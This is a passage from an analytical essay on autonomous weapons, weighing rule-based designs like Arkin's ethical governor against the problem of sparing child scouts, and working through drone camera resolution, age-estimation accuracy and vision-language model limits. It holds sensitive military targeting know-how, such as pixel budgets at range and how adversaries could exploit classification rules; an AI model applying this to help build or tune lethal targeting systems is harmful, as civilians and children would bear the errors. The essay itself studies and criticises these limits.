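4. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If it finds none, the weapon does not fire.
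5. It tries out different weapons and release points, throws out any that would break a prohibition, and picks the one with the least expected damage. A table gives the acceptable damage for each of five levels of military necessity. If no option is acceptable, the governor suppresses the attack.

An attack proceeds to the damage calculation only if the certainty score is at or above the threshold, no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. People can also stop the weapon through a companion program, the responsibility advisor, which Communications of the ACM describes as having a negative override, like a big red button.

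The fourth step affects whether the machine would attack the girl. Scharre assumed that a machine built to obey the law would shoot whenever the law allowed. Arkin's design would attack her only if someone had ordered attacks on enemy scouts. Given that order, it would attack her unless a prohibition mentioned children.

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The team had set the attack software to fire on every enemy it identified, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. Most people would welcome that result, though their reason would be the funeral rather than the status of the land. That prohibition would not have applied if the mourners had gathered in an unmarked field. In another test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital,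 a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi. The team described its figures for acceptable damage as purely hypothetical.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey replies that the governor is only a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet built. By itself it cannot distinguish a baby from a wounded soldier, or a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank, and it has no method for working out how the laws apply in an unfamiliar situation.

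Sharkey also objects to Arkin's names for parts of his software. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the phrase "wishful mnemonics" for labels such as UNDERSTAND, which describe what a programmer hopes the code will do. He suggested renaming such code something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. Arkin's prohibition on attacks near landmarks begins with the condition "TargetDiscriminated". Renaming that condition G0034 makes it obvious that the decision about who is a fighter is made elsewhere. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) makes the same complaint about a variable that Arkin named "guilt". This number rises with each violation, which people have to report to the machine, and the weapon stops firing once the number passes a limit. The article suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name.

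Arkin concedes much of this. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls his research "baby-steps", far from a system anyone could field, and counts telling targets apart among the unsolved problems. He does not think a weapon needs a person's full moral faculties, provided that people use it in narrow and highly specific situations. In an interview with Robohub, he said that the logic need not be deep, because so much is explicit in many cases. There is nothing wrong with designing the rules before the perception exists, but the governor is evidence only about the rules, which are the easier half of the problem.

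### Writing a rule for the girl

Suppose the perception problem were largely solved, so that a weapon could measure a person's height, recognise a rifle and even detect a bomb. Its orders are to attack anyone fighting against its side or reporting its position. The designer wants it to spare the girl and starts with an exception for anyone shorter than 1.45 metres.

The height limit now protects the girl, but it also protects a small fifteen-year-old who is aiming a rifle at a patrol, which leaves the patrol in danger. An enemy who worked out the limit would give rifles to its shortest recruits.

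The designer therefore removes the protection from anyone carrying a weapon. This lets the autonomous weapon attack the armed teenager, but it also exposes Sharkey's children with their empty rifles and any herder who carries the family gun against wolves. Even an autonomous weapon that was usually good at recognising rifles would make some mistakes. In a 2008 newsletter article, Sharkey imagined a robot killing a child who pointed an ice cream at it because she wanted to share. An enemy could also hand a child a broken rifle and film the attack. The designer could narrow the exception to people who are firing, which would protect all these children but let an armed teenager shoot first.

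In the next case, a nine-year-old walks towards a checkpoint with a bomb that adults have strapped to her. She is not firing anything, so the weapon does not attack her and the people at the checkpoint may die. The designer adds a rule that the weapon may attack anyone carrying a bomb towards people. Now it may kill a child who is trying to reach the soldiers for help, even though guards could have cleared the area and shouted at her to stop. A further exception for duress would need a visible sign of it, because no sensor can detect a threat made against her parents that morning. The designer might choose raised hands, but once the enemy learned this, willing bombers would raise their hands too.

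The height rule also protects a forty-year-old fighter who is 1.42 metres tall, so he can scout without the weapon attacking him. If the designer removes the protection from anyone with a beard or an adult's build, the fighter can shave and wear a loose coat. The girl may now lose her protection if she goes out in her mother's coat on a cold morning, because she may look like an adult.

By this stage the orders are roughly these: attack anyone who is fighting us or reporting our position, unless they are short and do not look adult, but attack them even then if they are firing or carrying a bomb towards people, except when their hands are up. These orders still do not protect a thirteen-year-old lookout who is tall for their age.

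Each patch fails because the weapon detects only a sign of what the designer cares about. It treats height as a sign of age, age as a sign of how much a child understands, a rifle as a sign of danger, and raised hands as a sign of coercion. These signs are usually reliable, but an enemy will look for the cases where they are not.

Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, answers that weaker forces have posed as civilians for centuries to deceive the people controlling weapons, and nobody has concluded that those weapons are indiscriminate. He is right that being open to such tricks does not by itself make a weapon indiscriminate. A trick works more widely against identical drones than against soldiers, who vary, but updating every drone at once is much quicker than retraining an army.

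Four patches by one imaginary designer do not prove that a better list is impossible. A team that tested thousands of cases might write rules that work well in one valley against one enemy, at least for a while. The designer could also stop after the height rule and leave decisions about armed children to soldiers. That would avoid most of the wrongful killings but add some risk for the patrol, and further patches would not remove the need to choose who should bear the risk.

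### Narrow settings, soldiers and good results

Schmitt's main reply to the critics rejects premise 1 for some places. A weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian may still be lawful against a tank formation in remote desert, or when warships use it on the high seas far from shipping routes, because no civilians are present to be confused with the targets. A short list of rules may capture everything that matters in such places. The reply is a good one for empty deserts and open seas, but it does not help with a hillside next to a village, where one small figure might be a herder, a scout or both.

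Another reply is that soldiers also work under written rules, and nobody thinks that gaps in those rules make soldiers unfit to fight. This casts doubt on how much the conclusion matters, without disputing premise 1. The usual answer is that soldiers fill the gaps themselves. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* quotes Peter Asaro, who points out that rules of engagement mix law with politics, public relations and strategy, and often seem vague to the soldiers who have to apply them. *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey 2012) quotes Major Daniel Davis, a veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan, who wrote that a machine cannot sense that something is wrong and act on it without orders. He also thought that a machine cannot work within the commander's intent, meaning the purpose behind an order, which subordinates use to decide what to do when the order no longer fits.

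Schieman, who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, gives an example of how much judgement it takes to apply a rule. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. In recent counter-insurgency wars, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because insurgents also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. The local rule is legally defensible, but it conflicts with the reason for protecting ambulances. A soldier who sees men lifting a casualty into an unmarked van can notice this conflict and hesitate, while a machine given only the local rule has no basis for detecting it.

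Dancy, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles*, thinks we can rely on people "by and large to do what is right in the circumstances" without principles to tell them. That is a generous assumption in war, because soldiers also judge badly in cases the rules don't cover. Whether machines could do better is partly a question of how many errors each makes.

Danaher compares errors using an invented example. A soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misses relevant facts. A weapon with no moral judgement picks the wrong target 5% of the time. It seems odd to prefer the soldier. This reply can accept both premises and deny only that a weapon must exercise moral judgement before anyone may use it. Purves and his co-authors accept that such a weapon might make fewer factual and practical mistakes, but they insist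 that people in combat should act for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do. They consider this a strong objection, but one that saving enough lives could outweigh.

The reason a weapon spares someone matters, even if the girl would presumably not care about it, because it affects what happens in the next case. The governor held its fire because the mourners were in a cemetery, and it would not have spared them in a field. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a soldier who concludes that a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him. The man is a civilian, but the charity also treats fighters, so the soldier was right by luck, and the same reasoning would fail if the next patient were a fighter.

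An average error rate can hide this sort of luck. If one case in a thousand involved a child scout and the weapon got every one wrong, its overall error rate would rise by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

### Learning from examples

The most damaging reply disputes premise 2. Sharkey's comparison with a knitting pattern fits software written line by line. But as Danaher points out in Philosophical Disquisitions, machine learning lets a machine infer principles from sample cases, so nobody has to define "civilian". Language models weaken the premise further, because an officer can give them an order in ordinary words, including words like "reasonable" that nobody has managed to translate into code. Experiments are needed to test whether the models apply those words as a sensible officer would.

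Premise 2 is therefore false if it is about explicit rules. A critic can repair it by saying that a machine acts only on what people have specified or what it has learned in training. The difficulty is then in choosing the training examples rather than writing the rules.

To train a system on a picture of the sleeping boy in uniform with a gun beside him, someone has to label the picture "attack" or "hold fire". A labeller who follows the US manual will choose one, and a labeller who agrees with Provost will choose the other. If both work on the same project, the system will learn a blend of their opinions that neither holds and no lawyer has approved. Hart's problem also applies to training examples, because people cannot collect examples of cases they have not imagined, just as they cannot write rules for them.

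Examples of restraint are also harder to collect than examples of attacks. A strike usually leaves footage and a report, but when the Rangers let the girl walk away, they produced no record labelling her a lawful target who was rightly spared. A designer could stage such scenes with actors or generate them by computer, but would first have to think of them and then decide the right answer for each.

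Schieman also worries that even a good set of examples might not teach a system the exact rule. The law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, without exception. A machine trained on thousands of lawful decisions would learn, at best, a close approximation of that rule, perhaps that one does not attack civilians if other things are equal. Nobody could be sure which version it had learned, because nobody can read the rule off the trained network.

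Designers can respond by combining the two methods, using a learned system to recognise people and a written prohibition, as in Arkin's governor, that nothing can override. A lawyer could check the prohibition. But if the rule is "never attack a child", the learned system still has to classify each person as a child or an adult, and its classifications will depend on the training pictures people chose and the ages they assigned to them.

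## Telling a child from an adult at a distance

Software can estimate a person's age from their face, the size and proportions of their body, or the way they walk. The accuracy of each method depends mainly on how much of the person the camera captures, and a weapon may have to make the estimate from hundreds of metres away.

### Faces, bodies and walking

Engineers train a facial age estimator on photographs of people whose ages they know, and it returns an age in years instead of a label. Young children have small jaws and large eyes for the size of their faces, while adults may have beards, heavier jaws and creased skin. The program needs a fairly sharp, well-lit picture, preferably from the front, to pick up these details.

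To measure a person's height, a program draws a box around them and uses their distance to convert the box's height from pixels to metres. A laser or a terrain map can supply the distance, but any error in it causes the same percentage error in the height. If the distance estimate is 10% too high, a 1.60 m teenager is measured as a 1.76 m adult. Body proportions avoid this problem because the distance affects the head and the body equally. A child of seven is roughly six heads tall and an adult more than seven, but measuring the head accurately takes more pixels than measuring the whole body.

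Analysing gait, the way a person walks, requires video. The program follows the person's outline through several strides and measures the length and rhythm of the steps. Young children take shorter, quicker and less regular steps than adults. The legs have to be visible for a few seconds, and a long robe, a heavy load or a steep path can change or hide the pattern.

Walking speed alone does little to distinguish children from adults. In *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) labelled 530 children and 2,477 adult walkers in very detailed street video shot from the side. The children averaged 0.90 metres per second and the adults 1.09, but speeds within each group typically varied by about 0.3 either way. If the speeds follow bell curves, the best cutoff speed would sort only about six people in ten correctly, compared with five by chance. Adults accompanying a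 child averaged 0.87, slightly slower than the children.

The labels are also based on appearance, because nobody had dates of birth. Software first picked out likely children by their size and proportions, and people then checked everyone by eye. A program that matched these labels perfectly would therefore have matched other people's impressions of age, which could be wrong.

### Age estimates from good photographs

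The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial age estimators on about 11.5 million government photographs. Its main measure is mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. On one set of visa photographs, the best algorithm's error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 33 algorithms as of August 2025. It also reports false positives under Challenge-25, a rule shops use for alcohol sales. The legal limit is 18, but staff ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25, so most mistakes fall within the seven-year margin. A false positive is a child whom the software estimates to be 25 or over.

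| True age | Average error, best and worst algorithm | Share put at 25 or over, best and worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.7 and 8.9 years | not given |
| 14 | 1.8 and 10.4 years | 0.1% and 24.6% |
| 15 | 1.9 and 11.3 years | 0.4% and 33.6% |
| 16 | 2.0 and 11.7 years | 0.8% and 44.4% |
| 17 | 2.2 and 11.7 years | 1.9% and 52.2% |

The error figures come from Mexican visa photographs, and the false-positive figures come from photographs taken in US immigration offices. Accuracy depends heavily on the algorithm. The middle-ranked one misjudged the age of fifteen-year-olds by about 3.7 years. Small children's ages are easier to estimate, and the best algorithm was off by about nine months on average for five-year-olds.

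An army could borrow the shop's rule and have its weapon spare anyone who looks under 25. With the best algorithm, fewer than 2% of seventeen-year-olds would lose that protection. But the same algorithm judged only about 10% of twenty-year-olds to be 25 or over, so the weapon would also spare about nine in ten fighters of that age. A shop can ask a twenty-year-old for a passport, but a drone has no equivalent check, and an army fighting mostly young men would soon want a lower age threshold.

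Accuracy also varies with sex and with region of birth, which the tests use as a rough proxy for ethnicity. Four algorithms from two developers overestimated the age of fourteen-year-old West African girls by five to seven years on average, compared with one to three years for East European boys. Regula's algorithm, one of the most accurate overall, put 7% of seventeen-year-old East African girls at 25 or over, but 0.3% of East African boys. NIST finds that errors are almost always higher for female faces and does not know why.

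These gaps would matter in a weapon because the dangerous mistake is to judge a child to be older than they are. The NIST regional groups include Sierra Leone, Liberia, Somalia and Sudan, where armed groups have used many children. Accuracy has improved somewhat. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a trade-press article on the May 2026 results, reports that one developer had brought its average error for East African faces below 3.5 years, and that the lowest Challenge-25 false positive rate was 1.7%.

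All of these results come from pictures of people who were close to a camera and mostly facing it. Even so, picture quality affected accuracy. NIST reports that the centres of the eyes are on average 69 pixels apart in the visa photographs and 38 in a set of webcam pictures from border crossings. Most algorithms did worse on the border pictures, and one algorithm's error for East African women typically grew by 3.9 years. When a picture was poor, the algorithms usually still returned an estimate, but a less accurate one.

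In 2026 NIST began to highlight how errors in age estimates vary with the distance between the eyes in the image. *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, in Biometric Update, gives only one figure, an error of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30 whose eyes were 120 to 199 pixels apart. The chief executive of Yoti, the company whose algorithm achieved this result, singled it out, so it probably shows the technology at its best. The result doesn't cover teenagers or faces that appear small in the image.

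### What a camera records at 300 metres

Suppose a drone carries a camera 4,000 pixels wide with a 60-degree view. If the pixels share the view equally, each covers 0.015 degrees, or about 0.00026 radians. Multiplying by the distance gives the width that one pixel covers at 300 m:

300 m × 0.00026 ≈ 0.08 m

Seen side-on, a 1.75 m adult is about 22 pixels tall and a 1.25 m child about 16. (An ordinary flat-field lens gives closer to 9 cm per pixel in the middle of the picture, so both would be a pixel or two shorter.) A face is two or three pixels high. The eyes are about 6 cm apart, so both can fall within a single pixel. This camera would have to be about six metres from the person to match even the border webcam. Facial age estimation is therefore useless at 300 m without a much stronger lens.

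Size is a more promising cue. The girl in Scharre's story was five or six, perhaps 1.10 m tall, and would have appeared about 14 pixels high, compared with 22 for an adult. On size alone, she would be among the easiest child scouts to recognise. If the software misplaces the top of the head and the feet by a pixel each, its height estimate can be 16 cm out. With an error that large, it would rarely mistake a five-year-old for a grown man, but it could easily mistake a fourteen-year-old boy for one.

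The lack of detail affects proportions and gait more. The heads of the 1.25 m child and the adult are both between two and three pixels high. If the software measures the child's head as three pixels, the child appears about five heads tall, but if it measures two, the child appears eight heads tall, like an adult. A lower leg is about one pixel wide, so the software can measure little of the stride.

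Normal eyesight resolves about a sixtieth of a degree, or roughly 9 cm at 300 m, so an unaided soldier would see no more detail than this camera does.

Drones also tend to look down, and a steep view foreshortens a standing person. The height that remains visible is the true height multiplied by the cosine of the camera's angle below the horizontal. With the distance fixed at 300 m, the figures are:

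| Camera angle below horizontal | Adult of 1.75 m | Child of 1.25 m | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 22 pixels | 16 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 45° | 15 pixels | 11 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 60° | 11 pixels | 8 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 75° | 6 pixels | 4 pixels | 2 pixels |

These figures ignore body thickness, which adds a little to both people's apparent height at steep angles. The adult still appears 40% taller at every angle in the table, so software can correct for a known angle. But at 75 degrees, an error of one pixel amounts to about 30 cm in height. From directly overhead, only heads and shoulders are visible, perhaps six pixels across for the adult and four for the child, and a coat or a bundle can make the child look as wide as the adult.

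Thermal cameras, which many drones carry for night use, record heat instead of reflected light. They lose most of the detail in a face but keep the outline of the body. They also tend to have far fewer pixels. With a common sensor 640 pixels wide and the same 60-degree view, the adult would be less than four pixels tall and the child two or three. Military thermal cameras usually have a narrower view, so a person at the same distance covers more pixels.

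### Few children in the aerial data

A machine-learning system might use subtle combinations of clues that this calculation omits, but it would need many examples of children seen from the air, and public datasets contain few useful ones.

*The P-DESTRE* (Kumar, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2020) describes drone footage of 269 volunteers on university campuses in Portugal and India. The labels include age bands for 0 to 11 and 12 to 17, but the volunteers were students, and over 90% of them were aged 18 to 24. The drones flew only 5.5 to 6.7 metres up, with the camera angled at least 45 degrees downwards, but people more than 40 metres from the camera still appeared very small and were often blurred.

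*Estimation of Human Condition at Disaster Site Using Aerial Drone Images* (2023) describes staged disaster scenes whose roles include students, office workers, runners and rescuers. Only one role, "woman with child", involves a child. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration*, filmed from heights of 10 and 15 metres and labelled everyone "person". They note that even moving between those two heights changes the geometry substantially and degrades the picture.

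From higher up, software has trouble finding people at all. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 150 papers from the past decade. One standard detector lost about half its accuracy when researchers switched it from ground-level pictures to drone pictures taken from 30 to 100 metres up. Another lost about 30% on a set of beach scenes where many people are 2 to 20 pixels in size. Both detectors are older designs, and training on aerial pictures helps.

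Still, detecting a person takes far less detail than estimating an age, so a weapon may be able to find and attack someone from a distance at which it cannot tell whether that person is a child. The survey covers detecting people, identifying them, and recognising the same person again in another view, but not estimating their age. There seems to be no public test of telling children from adults in drone video. There may be one in thermal video, but the survey mentions its thermal datasets only for detecting people. Armed forces may also have run such tests without publishing them.

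### Fifty children among a thousand armed people

Suppose, generously, that an army has a detector that is right 90% of the time for children and 90% of the time for adults. It faces 1,000 armed people, of whom 50 are children. The detector flags 45 of the children and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 adults. Only about a third of the people it flags are children:

45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32

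If a flag makes the weapon hold fire, the detector leaves 5 children exposed instead of 50, but also spares 95 adult fighters. A commander whose troops are under fire may mainly notice that two in three flags protect an adult, and ask the engineers for fewer false alarms. Suppose the engineers reduce false flags to 2% of adults, and the detector then recognises only 60% of the children. It now spares 19 adults by mistake, but misses 20 children instead of 5.

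An overall accuracy score would hide this problem. The original detector classifies 900 of the 1,000 people correctly, while a program that labelled everyone an adult would classify 950 correctly and protect none of the children.

The result also depends on how common children are. If only 5 of the 1,000 were children, the same detector would flag about 4 or 5 of them along with roughly 100 adults, and about 96% of its flags would be wrong. Soldiers who saw so many false flags might start to ignore them, although each flag would still be a good reason to look again.

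### Older teenagers and malnutrition

The example treats all children as equally hard to recognise, but they are not. Suppose 40 of the 50 children are aged 15 to 17. A detector that recognises all the younger children but only half of the older ones would miss 20 children.

Appearance is a poor guide to whether an older teenager is under 18. Most girls have almost stopped growing by fifteen, and many boys have less than ten centimetres left to grow, which is about one pixel at 300 m. Age estimates from even a good photograph of the face are wrong by about two years on average, enough to mistake a seventeen-year-old for a nineteen-year-old. Because no visible change marks the age of 18, a weapon programmed to spare everyone younger will attack some older teenagers, spare many young adults, or both. A better camera will reduce these errors only slightly.

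A lower limit, such as the age of 12 that Pack proposed, would be easier to apply because most mistakes near the limit would be between younger and older children. But it would leave most of the teenagers unprotected.

Malnutrition makes body size a less reliable sign of age. Children who go hungry for years grow up shorter and may reach puberty later, so a sixteen-year-old can have the build of a twelve-year-old. Looking younger would tend to protect the sixteen-year-old, but many adults in the same area will also be short, and a height limit based on well-fed people would spare many of them. If the army lowered the limit to suit local adults, tall children would lose their protection.

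A child who has spent years outdoors may look older in the face than a child of the same age who has not, and Hanaoka and colleagues list sun-damaged skin among the things an age estimator has to handle. The children in their tests were visa applicants, and probably few were malnourished, so the error rates may not apply to children who have lived through years of war and hunger.

### Getting a better look

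The 300-metre example uses a wide lens, but a drone could use a narrower one. At the same distance, a lens with a view of about 1.2 degrees would put some 38 pixels between a person's eyes, as many as the border webcam. It would cover a strip less than seven metres wide, so another camera would have to find the person first, and the drone would have to hold the lens very steady. Heat and moving air also blur pictures over long distances with any lens.

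Armed forces have sometimes used better optics to see more ground instead of more detail. Nguyen and colleagues describe Gorgon Stare, an American system that filmed an area of 10 by 10 kilometres from 7,000 metres up, at 15 cm per pixel. At that scale, an adult's shoulders would be about three pixels across and a child's about two. An American intelligence programme that began in 2021 is closer to what a weapon would need. It develops software to identify people by their faces and bodies from 300 metres and beyond. The programme aims to establish identity, not age, but software could estimate age from the same pictures. Some cases may remain unclear even with sharper pictures, since drone crews have disagreed about whether the people on their screens were children.

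Repeated views also help. If the errors in different pictures are independent, averaging 25 estimates cuts the random part of the error to a fifth, but it does not reduce errors that all the pictures share. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimators on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took in almost the same pose, mostly on consecutive days. The estimates typically jumped by one to three years from one day to the next. Averaging would smooth out those jumps, but the six algorithms in the first round of tests nearly always overestimated his age, often by about five years. In a similar trial with frames from a phone video, NIST found that an algorithm's estimates stayed consistently above or consistently below the person's true age. Views from different angles help more than extra frames from one angle. A circling drone, for example, can measure height from the side and then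 record how the person walks.

The best argument for machines here is that a drone can approach someone without endangering a crew. At 30 metres, the camera in the example would show an adult about 220 pixels tall and a child about 160, which is plenty for judging size and proportions. The eyes would be about eight pixels apart, still too few to match the photographs in the published tests. A small attack drone flying at 20 metres per second covers those last 30 metres in a second and a half, so it would have to classify the person and turn away almost at once. A slower pass would leave more time, but it would also warn the person and give anyone nearby a chance to shoot the drone down. It is usually worth losing a cheap drone to find out that the figure with the goats is six years old, unless the enemy attacks before a replacement arrives.

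## Working out what a person is doing and why

Suppose a drone has flown close enough to determine the girl's age. Its software correctly identifies a child of about six, two goats and a handheld radio. To recognise that she is a scout, the software would also have to infer her purpose from her route, where she looks and what children in that valley normally do.

One way to make the inference is to start with how common each explanation is and then adjust for each clue. Suppose that one in 200 children who pass a patrol with goats is scouting, so the odds are 1 to 199. Circling the soldiers and staring at them might be ten times as likely from a scout as from a herder, which raises the chance of scouting to about 5%. If the drone also picks up a radio signal that is fifty times as likely from a scout, the odds become about five to two, or a little over 70%:

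(1 ÷ 199) × 10 × 50 ≈ 2.5

All three starting figures in this calculation are invented, and an army would struggle to find real ones because nobody has counted the children who scout while herding goats. Staring is hardly evidence in a village where children always stare at foreign soldiers. Multiplying the clues also assumes that they are independent, which is false if bold children are more likely both to stare and to play with their father's radio.

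The Rangers assumed that an adult had given the girl the radio and sent her to scout, because five-year-olds do not take up reconnaissance by themselves. A machine's camera would not show that adult. Even if the machine were certain that she was scouting, it could not conclude from that alone that someone had sent her. It would need knowledge of how five-year-olds behave from another source, and without it the machine would miss one of the main reasons for sparing her.

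### A mother and two toy guns

Human Rights Watch's 2012 report gives the example of a frightened mother running after her two children and yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier could identify with her fear, recognise the game and conclude that nobody means any harm. An autonomous weapon might detect only two armed people and a third person running towards it.

Better measurement would solve part of this. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), suggests that a machine might identify enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Such a machine would probably not flag two children with plastic guns, but it would still flag a herder with a real one. Tracking software could also show that the mother's path ends at the children and that she turns when they turn,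 so she is running after them and not charging the soldier, but she might be running to join them. To choose the right explanation, the software needs to take into account that parents fear for their children and that soldiers sometimes shoot people who point guns at them.

Human Rights Watch thinks soldiers get this understanding partly from their own feelings. It relies on Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, who argued in 2012 that separating fighters from civilians in a mixed crowd often requires working out people's intentions. People can do this by using themselves as a model. Someone who sees the mother's face imagines being afraid for a child, and so predicts what she will do next. A machine without emotions can't make predictions this way.

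The argument works only if there is no other way to make the prediction, but people also predict behaviour from patterns they have seen. For example, a nurse who has never been drunk knows fairly well what a drunk patient will do.

Software relies on patterns of this kind. *IntentVLM* (2026) describes a system that takes a video and a question about what someone in it intends. The system uses two vision-language models, which are programs trained on images and text that can describe a scene and answer questions about it. One model lists varied possible intentions, and the other picks the most likely. The system was trained on first-person video, as if filmed by a robot watching people, labelled with the people's true intentions. It predicted intentions more accurately than general video models did, and its design does not require it to feel anything, so at least some intentions can be predicted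 without emotion.

The more modest claim that emotion helps in unfamiliar cases still stands. The second model in IntentVLM can choose only from the list the first one wrote. If "adults sent her to report on us" is not on that list, the system cannot reach that explanation, whereas a soldier who remembers being a child might think of it at once. People also still do better on some tests. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) surveys research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want and believe, and includes a benchmark on which several leading vision-language models did worse than human participants.

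Having emotions does not guarantee that someone will understand what a person is doing either, because fear can make it harder to recognise a child's game. In November 2014, a police officer in Cleveland, Ohio, shot dead Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old with a replica pistol, within seconds of arriving.

### What AI researchers mean by common sense

AI researchers use "common sense" to mean knowledge that almost every adult has and hardly anyone states. Some of it is about objects, such as knowing that a radio in a bag is still there after the bag closes. Some is about people and their motives, such as knowing that small children mostly do what adults tell them and that parents run towards a child in danger. Customs also matter, because in some countries men fire rifles into the air at weddings, and a system that did not know this could mistake a wedding for an attack.

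John McCarthy, a founder of the field, proposed in 1959 that a program could hold such knowledge as logical statements and draw conclusions from them. Ten years later, he and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with this approach, called the frame problem. If the girl walks behind a wall, a person assumes that she still has her radio and that the mountain has not moved. A logical program has to derive these facts from statements it has been given. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 statements, each recording that some action leaves some fact unchanged.

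Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Meanwhile, philosophers including Daniel Dennett had drawn a broader question from the original problem, about how a system can identify which of its thousands of facts matter at the moment without checking every one. Critics of autonomous weapons have a very similar worry. The girl's age matters and the colour of her goats does not, but in another valley a coloured collar might be a signal.

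In 1984, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades typing millions of statements of everyday knowledge into a computer. Cyc had some specialised uses, but few researchers think it came close to an ordinary person's grasp of everyday situations. A lot of common sense, such as knowing how a child walks when she is pretending not to look at someone, is hard to put into sentences.

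Current models instead learn from text and images, and they associate goats with herders because the two often appear together in that data. This has largely solved the problem of giving machines everyday knowledge, so Sharkey's 2012 complaint that robots lack common-sense reasoning is now too broad. It is less clear that the models apply this knowledge properly when a scene is unusual. A child with goats is nearly always herding, so the knowledge that lets a model recognise herding also makes it likely to overlook a child with goats who is scouting.

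### Pictures that break expectations

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ContraSense, a set of computer-generated pictures that defy expectations, such as a black banana, a burning ice cube and a cat that towers over city buildings. Five people checked the pictures and corrected the questions. For each picture, a model answers six multiple-choice questions about things like colour, number and whether an object is odd. On the main score, it gets credit for a picture only if all six answers are right.

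| | Counterintuitive pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 96.04% | not given |
| GPT-4.1 (best model) | 60.03% | 86.08% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (best open model) | 54.02% | 91.95% |
| GPT-4o | 52.11% | 85.44% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B (lowest open model) | 35.89% | 80.97% |

People scored 96.04%, and no model scored close to that. The four open models, which anyone can download, scored 38 to 45 percentage points lower on the strange pictures than on ordinary ones. The four closed models scored 26 to 34 points lower.

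Requiring all six answers to be correct gives the models lower scores than they would get on single questions. If errors were independent, a model that answered each question correctly 92% of the time would score about 61% (0.92⁶), roughly what GPT-4.1 achieved. A strict score still suits weapons fairly well, because one wrong fact about a person can get them killed.

The comparison with ordinary pictures exaggerates the effect of strangeness because, for those pictures, Lin and colleagues replaced the questions about oddity with questions about what objects are for. The models averaged over 95% on the ordinary reasoning question even after the researchers replaced the pictures with random noise, so that question hardly tested vision. GPT-4.1 wrote the captions and questions, which may have helped it. It was the newest model tested and dates from April 2025, so the results are weak evidence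 about the best models of late 2026.

GPT-4.1 scored 62% when an object was in the wrong place, such as a boat in a bathroom, but only 45% when an object's state or use was wrong, such as someone using a banana as a phone. Goats that serve as cover for reconnaissance are closer to the second kind of case, because they are being put to an unusual use. But ContraSense measures whether a model reports strange things that are in plain view, such as a banana held to the ear. Recognising the girl as a scout would mean doubting a scene that looked entirely normal.

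*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a simpler task, describing how one object differs from similar objects around it. GPT-4o scored 89.2 out of 100 on artificial grids of shapes but 47.6 on photographs. The score counts both missed features and wrongly named ones, so a model could detect the odd object and still lose marks for calling the difference "pattern" instead of "colour".

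Good scores can mislead as well. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) used a popular test of whether models can tell if a particular object is in a picture. They randomly deleted three quarters of the image data before it reached the part of the model that produces answers. Accuracy fell by only about 3% in two models and showed no steady decline in two others. With no image at all, every model's accuracy dropped to near chance, so the models do use the picture, but rough information about it is often enough for them to answer correctly.

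The researchers then had an image editor replace the object with something unrelated, and asked the models whether the original object was there. The correct answer was always no, but the six models answered yes between 27% and 63% of the time, apparently because the rest of the scene still suggested the missing object. The largest model did worse than a much smaller one from the same family. All six were open models, and the strongest closed ones may do better. If a weapon's software made the same mistake, it could report that a man in a trench was holding a rifle when he was holding a crutch.

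Video adds movement, which provides much of the evidence about intention. *IntentQA* (2026) tests systems with questions about the hidden intentions of people in videos. It includes five contrast sets, which are groups of closely matched items designed to expose a system that relies on familiar patterns. Its own system, which achieved the best results, relies partly on a large language model such as GPT-4 reasoning from written captions of the video. A caption like "a girl walks past with two goats" would omit the long stare, and the language model could not recover it by reasoning.

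Reasoning from text also seems to be ahead of reasoning from video. According to *Video-Only ToM* (2026), models such as GPT-4 reason about other minds in a human-like way on some written tasks, but small changes to the input, or the addition of pictures or sound, can disrupt this. The survey of machine theory of mind describes a benchmark of long, realistic social videos on which seeing the video generally helped the models, though they struggled to combine it with the rest of what they knew. (What models choose to do once they have a description is a separate matter.)

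### Surrender, wounds and emblems

People communicate some intentions through agreed signals. They raise their hands, wave a white flag or paint a red cross on a roof so that strangers will understand them. These signals should be easier for a machine to recognise than a scout who is trying to look like a herder.

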